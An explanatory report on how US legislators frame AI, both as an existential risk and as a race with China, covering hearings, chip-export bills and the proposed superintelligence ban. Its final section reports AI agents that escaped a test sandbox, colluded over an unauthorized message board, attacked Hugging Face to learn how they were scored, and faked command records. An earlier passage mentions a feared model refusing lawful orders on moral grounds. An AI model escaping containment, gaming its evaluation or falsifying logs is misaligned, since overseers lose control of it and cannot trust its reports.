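# How Legislators Frame AI as an Existential Risk and as a Military Competition

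## What is framing, and where do lawmakers talk about AI?

Lawmakers describe artificial intelligence (AI) in two conflicting ways. In the race frame, they describe a contest with a rival state, usually China, that their own country must win. In the existential-risk frame, they describe a technology that could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many lawmakers use both. The choice matters because the race frame is mostly used to argue for building AI faster, and the existential-risk frame to argue for slowing down.

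The United States Congress has the largest record of this argument, and September 2026 provides a good example. On September 22, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

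### The parts of a frame

*Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), defines framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" to "make them more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is American news during the Cold War, which treated a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offense and American support for the other side as the remedy. In arguments about AI, the moral judgment is usually a claim about what people stand to lose, so "stakes" is a more convenient word for it.

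Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, included all four parts in a three-sentence social media post on 14 September 2026, which Common Dreams reproduced in *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). In his post, the problem is a technology that its makers "admit they can't control". The cause is "a few billionaires in Silicon Valley" who are racing to build it. The stakes are "your job, your freedom, or your life". The remedy is a ban on artificial superintelligence.

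The post does not mention China. Casar does use the word "racing", but he applies it to companies, and the next day he told a Washington conference that "no one can win the AI arms race". Counting race words in his remarks would group him with the people he was criticizing. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, faced the same problem when they searched more than 4,000 news articles from 2012 to 2019 for talk of AI competition. They sorted each use by purpose: to push for a change in policy, to explain the state of the world, or to criticize the competition frame itself. Americans who used the frame to push for change came most often from the tech sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

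In a counterpart to Casar's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued that if "killer robots" are inevitable, he would rather they be American than Chinese. Entman allows for frames with missing parts, and Cruz blames nobody in particular for the problem because he treats the robots as inevitable. He leaves listeners to infer the remedy, which is to build them first, and he excludes the possibility that neither country builds them. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a speaker includes. He noted that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the press carried two options, war soon or sanctions with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait fell outside the frame and so had little chance of influencing policy.

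The best-known evidence that wording alone can change people's choices comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other gave a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Given this wording, 72 percent chose the certain program. When the experimenters instead said that 400 people would die under that program, 22 percent chose it. A Senate debate differs greatly from a laboratory survey question, though, because listeners arrive with loyalties and hear the other side. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it swayed the audience.

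### What the main terms mean

Casar's remedy depends on what counts as superintelligence. The term usually means AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, but drafters define it differently. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, they had changed this to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The change matters because one could argue that the best models of 2026 already match people on a broad range of tasks. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

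Trump used "super intelligence" differently at the United Nations. He said he had ordered his administration to write it in place of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. A federal document from late 2026 may therefore use "super intelligence" to describe an ordinary chatbot.

Cruz's "killer robots" are what military lawyers call autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The Pentagon's test for them is whether people keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The definition doesn't require high intelligence, and a fairly simple munition that picks out radar signals and dives at them can meet it. A lawmaker can therefore worry about autonomous weapons without believing in superintelligence, and vice versa.

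An existential risk is one that could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some scholars use a lower threshold. The political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears (2020), for example, counted human-made dangers as existential threats if they could at least cause the collapse of civilization. Politicians use "existential" even more loosely, and a senator who calls a rival power an existential threat normally means a threat to the nation rather than to humanity.

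### Securitization

A group of scholars known as the Copenhagen school developed securitization theory in the 1990s. To securitize an issue is to present it as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) set out the components: a speaker who makes the claim, an audience that accepts or rejects it, a thing that needs protection (the "referent object"), a threat to its survival, and a call for measures beyond normal politics.

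Sanders went through the whole sequence in a Senate floor speech on 25 February 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). He addressed "Members of Congress and the American people" and said the human race needed protection from an AI that "could become independent of human control". He called for a moratorium on new AI data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. He also rejected the rival frame, saying that a contest with China to build an AI that destroys the planet "is not a race anyone should win".

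Theorists call this a securitizing move. It becomes securitization only if an audience accepts it, and Sanders was the only senator listed as a sponsor when he introduced the moratorium bill a month later. The term describes how Sanders argued and does not imply that he was right or wrong about the danger.

The theory fits a legislature a little awkwardly. Strictly, exceptional measures are ones for which a government bypasses its usual rules, and a bill that goes through committee and a vote follows those rules. But the bill's content can be exceptional. The Sanders–Casar ban carries prison terms of up to 20 years, which its sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went further in one respect. His testing bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have officials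 draw up options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization."

Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of humanity as a whole. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced the idea to describe security politics above the level of states. Buzan and Wæver had long argued that most security politics takes place between states because states can easily cast each other as threats, while speakers who invoke all of humanity struggle to find an audience. Applied to AI, this would give the race frame an advantage over the existential-risk frame, because China is a named adversary with an army, unlike a future machine.

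Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on a later study by Sears, who concluded that attempts to macrosecuritize global dangers have failed mainly because great powers put their rivalry first. But they think national and global security can sometimes align. If Washington forced AI companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, the motive would be national, but the same security measures would also keep dangerous models from terrorists. The two conflict when a government treats AI itself as something to win, because each state then has reason to spend more, take less care, and in the extreme case attack a rival's data centers before the rival pulls ahead.

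### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also separate two ways of talking about security, both distinct from ordinary politics. A warning about existential risk may count as threat language, despite the word "risk". They classify the best-known warning this way, the one-sentence 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

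| | Threat language | Risk language | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Direct harm to something valued, often from a named adversary, and urgent | Conditions that could lead to harm, often diffuse and with no enemy in view | A matter to measure and adjust |
| The response | Defense against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | Trade-offs with other goods |
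| What it justifies | Exceptional steps, including secrecy | Precaution, safety margins, regulation | Compromise |

To compare how different sources talk about AI, the researchers collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. The clearest contrast was between two official documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3 percent of all codes applied and "militarization" 1.6 percent. In a report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3 percent and "militarization" 10.7 percent. The researchers also counted 696 references to China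 in that report.

They attribute the difference mainly to institutional mandate, with defense bodies focusing on adversaries and civilian departments on what to regulate. They also suggest that threat language was associated with the first Trump administration and risk language with Biden's, but call this inconclusive because the sample is so small. A hand-picked sample of 25 texts can show that both kinds of language exist in official Washington, but not how common either is.

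The study also does not measure how legislators frame AI. Its texts come from agencies, technical bodies and the media, and it lists no lawmaker's statement among them. The sources closest to Congress are the commission's report and one from the Congressional Research Service, whose staff write briefings for members. "Militarization" accounted for 43.7 percent of the codings in the Research Service report, as might be expected in a document about AI and national security. That report is evidence of the information members were given. Learning what they said themselves requires studying their own words, as other researchers have done.

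### Where lawmakers speak

Lawmakers use those words in several places, some of which commit them to far more than others. A press release commits a member to very little, but it shows which line the office wants reporters to repeat. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promised to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", which combines anger at billionaires with fear of runaway AI in nine words. Social media posts like Casar's also commit a member to very little.

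A floor speech is longer, and the official record preserves it, though members may revise their remarks before the final printing. Colleagues rarely interrupt and are often absent. Floor speeches best show how a member's concerns fit together and how much space each one gets. Sanders's February speech contains the line about an existential threat to the human race, but most of it is about jobs and the wealth of the men who own the AI companies. Quoting that line alone would misrepresent the speech.

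Committees hold hearings to question witnesses and, in principle, gather evidence. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compiles records of 32,697 congressional hearings held between 1997 and January 2024, describes how television and the internet turned hearings into political theater for a remote audience. A member may ask a sharp question about killer robots to get a video clip. Hearings are still good evidence of which experts a committee chose to hear and which claims members challenged. However, committees do not have to publish transcripts, and those they do publish can take months or years to appear, so accounts of recent AI hearings rely on video and press reports.

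Letters to an agency or a company aren't binding, but they carry signatures and usually a specific request, so they are useful for tracing alliances, especially between members who would never appear together in public. A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it on. Members have more trouble misrepresenting their positions there because they have to accept or reject exact wording, often in a recorded vote. A markup may show, for example, that a senator who has warned of catastrophe for a year opposes the clause that would address it. Markups are limited as evidence because most bills never get one.

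A bill's opening statements and its operative clauses need to be read separately. Many bills open with findings or a "sense of Congress", which explain the bill's purpose but don't require anyone to do anything. When a bill is introduced, the phrase "Congress finds that" reflects only the sponsor's view. The operative clauses that follow show what the sponsor would require people to do.

Sanders's moratorium bill shows how much a bill's findings can differ from its operative clauses. The findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity, and warnings from Elon Musk and other industry leaders. His office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites similar testimony. The clauses halt the construction and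 upgrading of large data centers until Congress passes laws on subjects including job losses, electricity bills, the climate and union wages. They refer to extinction only through the phrase "the future of humanity", in the condition that federal officials review AI products before release. Another section bans exports of advanced computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

Hawley's bill has the opposite structure, with a mild "sense of Congress" and strong language in the operative part. The "sense of Congress" is one sentence on opportunities and risks that mentions national security and the labor market but not extinction. The operative part would require the Energy Department to test advanced systems and help Congress judge whether they could "pose existential threats to humanity". The official text from the U.S. Congress lists the "adverse AI incidents" that the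 tests are meant to anticipate, with loss of control first and weaponization by a foreign adversary second. A developer who refuses to take part would pay at least $1 million a day.

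## How did a race with China become the standard argument?

Congress held its first hearing devoted entirely to AI in the fall of 2016. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge, titled it "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Most of his opening statement, which his office published as *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with hospitals, self-driving cars and economic growth. Near the end he warned that ceding leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would leave the United States at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security. His evidence was a Wall Street Journal article about Chinese internet companies that wanted to compete head-to-head with American ones. He did not use the word "race", and he described the United States as the preeminent leader.

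Three of the five witnesses that day (Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University) later joined the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 final report proposed a program to address Cruz's worry. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that the country "must win the AI competition" that was intensifying its rivalry with China. They estimated that winning would take $40 billion for research, perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories, and hundreds of billions in federal spending in the years after. They also called it a competition over values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

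The commission was more careful than many who later borrowed its language. NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", since AI is not a single breakthrough. It also recommended talks with competitors about how AI might destabilize a crisis. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commission thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade. Four years later, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, opened a hearing by calling AI "the space race of the 21st century" (House Select Committee on the CCP, hearing transcript, 2025).

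By then chatbots had reached the public and companies were building data centers across the country, so the race frame could be applied to more issues. In May 2025 Cruz, now chairman of the full Commerce Committee, said that losing to China would be "catastrophic", as Fox Business reported in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the same year, called winning the race imperative. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". That month Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, said at a markup that the country was in an AI arms race. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* described his remark as routine.

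Earlier in January, Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, had told a House Ways and Means subcommittee that the line about having to win the AI race with China had become "commonplace". "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it," he said, and he asked what strategies lay behind it.

### A race to what?

Lawmakers use "race" for several different contests, and a strategy for one may not help with another, which partly answers Moore.

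In a race over model quality, the leader is whoever has the AI that performs best on tests. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, told Moolenaar's committee in April 2026 that China's best models were about seven months behind. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), attributed much of China's success to "distillation", in which Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts with an American AI company, send its model huge numbers of questions, and train their own models on the answers. He cited a report by the AI company Anthropic of more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts. He also argued that independent research would be unlikely to produce such a steady lag. The lag is suggestive, but it could also come from Chinese researchers reading what American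 ones publish, and Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds China up. This race has no set end, because each new model resets the comparison.

The race over chips is about who has the most computing power. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors strict controls, cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. McGuire expected the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027. The 2021 commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips, a target that can never be permanently met because it moves as China advances.

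A country can have excellent models and still fail to get them into its armed forces. The commission wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025, which is the closest anyone came to setting a deadline. But readiness is only a stage in an arms competition, because a rival can respond to it.

Market share and global standards are easier to confuse. Market share measures whose chips and models other countries buy, while standards are the technical rules and habits that come with those products. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Roll Call that countries that adopt American AI may also adopt American ideas about privacy and speech instead of China's. Of the five contests, the one over standards comes closest to having an end because countries can settle on a standard for years, though a new generation of technology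 can reopen it.

None of the five versions has a real finish line, but a sixth might. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued for it in *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). Because AI helps to improve other AI, he said, this is a race in which "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead." If he is right, a small lead could grow until nobody could catch the leader, and the race would be over. The same process worries people who fear losing control of AI, because machines would do more and more of the work of building their successors.

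At least up to the spring of 2026, the seven-month lag that Mahmood described gives little support to the idea of a compounding lead, which should widen over time. Mast sounded less sure of an ending that June, when he appeared with Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. In an article republished as Sen. Jim Banks' *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), the two men describe an "indefinite race". Such a race can justify permanently the sacrifices that a race with an end would justify only for a time.

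### One premise, opposite remedies

Republicans have most often used the race to argue for less regulation. The AI Action Plan said that to keep the lead, the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". At a hearing on broadband permits in September 2025, Guthrie compared how quickly China and the United States had built high-speed rail. He made his "arms race" remark the following January, during a markup of a bill that would let the president waive some environmental requirements for critical mineral refineries, whose products chipmakers need. Andy Barr, another Kentucky Republican, said the country was on the verge of losing the AI race because China was building coal-fired power plants. He wanted more American coal to power data centers.

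This reasoning has produced at least one law. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a bill to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, and presented it partly as a way to compete with China. He said China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years and the United States one, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026). He did not mention data centers in his remarks, though the White House says the law will help companies build them. The act sets deadlines for agencies, restricts who can sue, and gives opponents 150 days to challenge a permit in court, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The Senate passed it 63 to 32, with 14 Democrats in favor. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, warned that it would roll back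 major environmental protections.

Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, started from the same premise in January 2026 but reached a different remedy. He noted "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race", and said this was why the administration's decision to sell AI chips to China alarmed him. He accused Trump of trading away export controls, which limit what American companies may sell abroad, in tariff negotiations. In Entman's terms, Meeks and Barr agree on the stakes but disagree about the cause. Barr thinks Americans are falling behind because they build too little power, while Meeks thinks they are losing their lead because of Trump's decisions on chip sales and export controls.

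Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further in separating the two uses. She told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that Congress needs to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. In the same statement, she said that whatever people think about regulation, she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. She therefore accepts the race as a reason to keep chips from China but not as a reason to leave American companies alone.

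The race with China has become an argument for coal, refinery waivers, court deadlines and a chip embargo, and such broad use invites suspicion. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer at the Law Reform Institute, told Roll Call that the race narrative is "used to unlock" policies that Congress should judge on their own merits. He listed preemption of state AI laws, faster construction, federal purchasing and promotion of American products in allied markets. He also listed export controls, so his criticism applies to Democrats as well. But he said, "The competition itself is real," and Lang calls the stakes very high.

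That reply is sound, but it doesn't justify every policy on the list. Even if the race is real, a sponsor still has to show that a particular bill would change the gap between the two countries by enough to justify its costs. The link is fairly direct for chip controls, which would leave China with less computing power if they hold. It is less direct for the permitting law, where quicker approvals would have to lead to new power plants, then new data centers, then better AI. That law also covers many projects that have nothing to do with AI. It may well be good policy, but mostly for reasons other than China.

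### Deny China the chips, or sell them?

The chip dispute is harder, because both sides say they want to win the same race. Lang said the United States can try to prevent China from developing the technology, or try to make China depend on American products.

The Trump administration has both restricted and allowed chip sales to China. In April 2025, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare, it announced a ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits. Some months later it reversed itself, and in August it agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it said it would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, and Trump said the government would receive 25 percent.

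David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, gave the main argument for these decisions, that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case to Trump and Republican senators that December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), he said that export restrictions had not slowed China down and that Chinese customers would refuse deliberately weakened chips. He argued that selling them less would only help Huawei. At a hearing in June 2026, several Republican senators said that overly strict limits on American companies could benefit their Chinese competitors, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026).

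Mast answers that China does not keep civilian and military computing apart, so any chip sold to a Chinese company may end up serving the army. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, added at the June hearing that the chips would also help Chinese companies take foreign markets from American ones. If so, selling the chips could lose the market share it is meant to protect. The conservative economist Oren Cass used the Trump administration's own words against it when he told Mast's committee in January that the country should deny its adversaries advanced computing power. He then said he had copied the passage verbatim from the administration.

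The dispute is over whether controls hold China back more than they push it to build its own chips. McGuire's estimate of a widening gap supports the case for controls. On the other side, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reported that shares in the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads rose 500 percent on their first day of trading in December 2025. The rise shows that investors expect a large domestic market, but it is little evidence of how good the chips are. Smuggling complicates both sides' arguments. It suggests that controls leak, but also that Huawei's chips are not good enough, since Chinese buyers still break the law to get Nvidia's.

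The idea of making China dependent has hardly been tested. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes licensing records that Mast released that month. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. These approvals are evidence for Mast's worry about where the chips would go, even though the chips did not reach those buyers.

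### The chip bills

In 2025, Banks wrote the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips before anyone could sell them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defense policy law, the NDAA.

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act fared better. It originally required the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving certain sales, so that lawmakers could pass a resolution to block them. The Foreign Affairs Committee then added a two-year ban on selling the chips to China and other adversaries, which won over Meeks and other Democrats, according to Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).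 Sacks opposed the bill, endorsing a claim on X that it would handicap Trump in dealing with China.

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put three chip bills into the new NDAA. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed people, that his was the last approval the bills needed. The main proposals at that point were as follows.

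| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Dropped from the 2025 NDAA |
| SAFE Chips Act | Make officials refuse licenses for chips above the level already allowed, for at least 30 months | Introduced in the Senate in December 2025; not one of the three bills in the NDAA deal |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, and restrict Chinese use of such chips in foreign data centers | Leaders agreed to include it in the NDAA |
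| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders agreed to include it in the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, including tools from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron | Leaders agreed to include it in the NDAA |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House |

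The NDAA still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. It was also unclear how long the OVERWATCH ban would last. Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1 that the revised bill would make it permanent, while Eastland reported a few days later that it would last at least 18 months. The equipment makers won one concession in the MATCH Act, which will let their staff service restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier draft would have banned the work.

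### The Senate questions Jensen Huang

Shortly after giving his approval, Scott opened a televised hearing with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as the witness. Lau and colleagues trace the hearing to an October 29 New York Times article about Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. According to the newspaper, American intelligence officials considered her a Chinese asset and knew that she was close to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on November 12. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members directly.

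Scott's opening statement was a very pure example of the race frame. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott says "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that the race is "not simply about market share". The second remark rebuked Nvidia, which had based its case for selling to China on keeping customers there.

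Huang conceded that smugglers had moved computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly diverted anything. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him blaming a long supply chain, in which the chips went astray with "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating. He added that Megaspeed had obstructed some of Nvidia's inspections, after which Nvidia's top lawyer put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. He denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy.

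The senators' questions reflected the disagreement over causes. Warren cited a November 2025 interview in which Huang had said there was no diversion of chips to China, and accused him of lying. He replied that his statements had been truthful. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, blamed Huang's "cozy" relationship with Trump, and Huang confirmed that he had given $25 million toward the president's White House ballroom. Republicans mostly criticized the company and its chief executive. Banks asked why Huang now said the best chips should go to American companies first, when Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill to that effect and Huang had called it "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he did not recall making the comment.

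Neither party questioned the race itself, nor did Huang. He told the committee he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Moolenaar had already accused Nvidia of endangering "America's lead in the AI race", a phrase American companies had themselves found helpful for years. Nvidia had meanwhile made a concession on one of the bills. An industry group it belongs to had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible, but three days before the hearing Nvidia announced that it would require some of its overseas cloud customers to run software that can report where their chips are.

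## How did human extinction become a subject in Congress?

On June 22, 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the House Science Committee met to discuss how to keep the United States ahead in AI. In her opening statement, Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, listed the risks of misinformation, discrimination and weaker cybersecurity, followed by possible longer-term harm to the economy and national security. Then, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), she said, "Some have even posited existential risks to the very nature of our society." The words "some", "even" and "posited" all hedge the claim, and a threat to the nature of society is much milder than extinction.

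Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, came closer to the technical problem in his opening testimony, though he did not mention extinction. He asked Congress to fund research on "designing agents that will persistently follow a set of values in all situations" and to make companies report their largest training runs. He argued mostly on commercial grounds, saying that the United States could lose its lead after a serious accident, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

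The following year a bipartisan Senate group formed by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and build safeguards. Congress did little to follow up, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Bernie Sanders began to raise the subject of human extinction more directly in December 2025. In a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he wrote of "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI "could replace humans in controlling the planet", without saying whose fear it was. In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal ran Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. The line under its headline listed "jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race" as things AI kills.

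### Two meetings in April 2026

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press account from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that members worried about federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots, AI pornography that uses real people's likenesses, and the energy AI consumes. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared a different kind of loss of control from the one that worries Sanders. He feared that a model might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral.

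Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "in this AI race, we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should still seriously fund AI safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work.

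Other members used dramatic language about other dangers. Min, a California Democrat, said he feared "a revolution on our hands", referring to constituents feeling the effects of AI. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, imagined the house on fire in ten years and blamed Congress, which he did not trust to set basic rules.

Thirteen days later, Sanders held a 75-minute panel at the Capitol devoted entirely to the danger AI poses to humanity. The four panelists were the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT; David Krueger of the University of Montreal; and, by video from China, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Sanders said that the world's richest and most powerful people were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*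 (2026). He also said the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

Sanders asked the panelists whether Hinton was exaggerating when he estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction. All four said no, but they agreed on little else about how things might go. Tegmark put the risk of civilizational collapse above 20 percent. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng talked mostly about people misunderstanding the AI they already have and trusting it too much. "We don't need a superintelligence to bring catastrophic risk," he said. Sanders then summarized Zeng's view as a warning that without control the technology "could escape us with calamitous impacts", and Zeng confirmed the summary when asked. It had changed the subject of his warning from human misjudgment to AI escaping control.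 Later Zeng openly disagreed with Krueger and said that a superintelligence might turn out "super altruistic".

The event drew attention mainly because of the Chinese guests. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Neither reply, at least as Pekingnology reports them, addressed the extinction claim. Sanders went further in May, when his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* called on Trump and Xi Jinping to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence.

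### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until the summer of 2026, members of Congress who talked about AI escaping control could only describe it as a future possibility. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code.

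MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarizes an independent assessment published on August 26 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. More than 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to work separately had communicated through an unauthorized message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the system that scored their performance worked. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully faked records of the commands they ran, though METR described this as small-scale.

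Sanders used the incident on September 3, the day he and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) opened with lines from the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice final now", and asked readers whether heroic soldiers had written them. Sanders introduced his account of the events with "I am not a computer scientist, but here is what I have been told". The facts he gave broadly match METR's. He mentioned that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was evaluating them, but readers will probably remember the opening comparison to self-sacrificing soldiers better.

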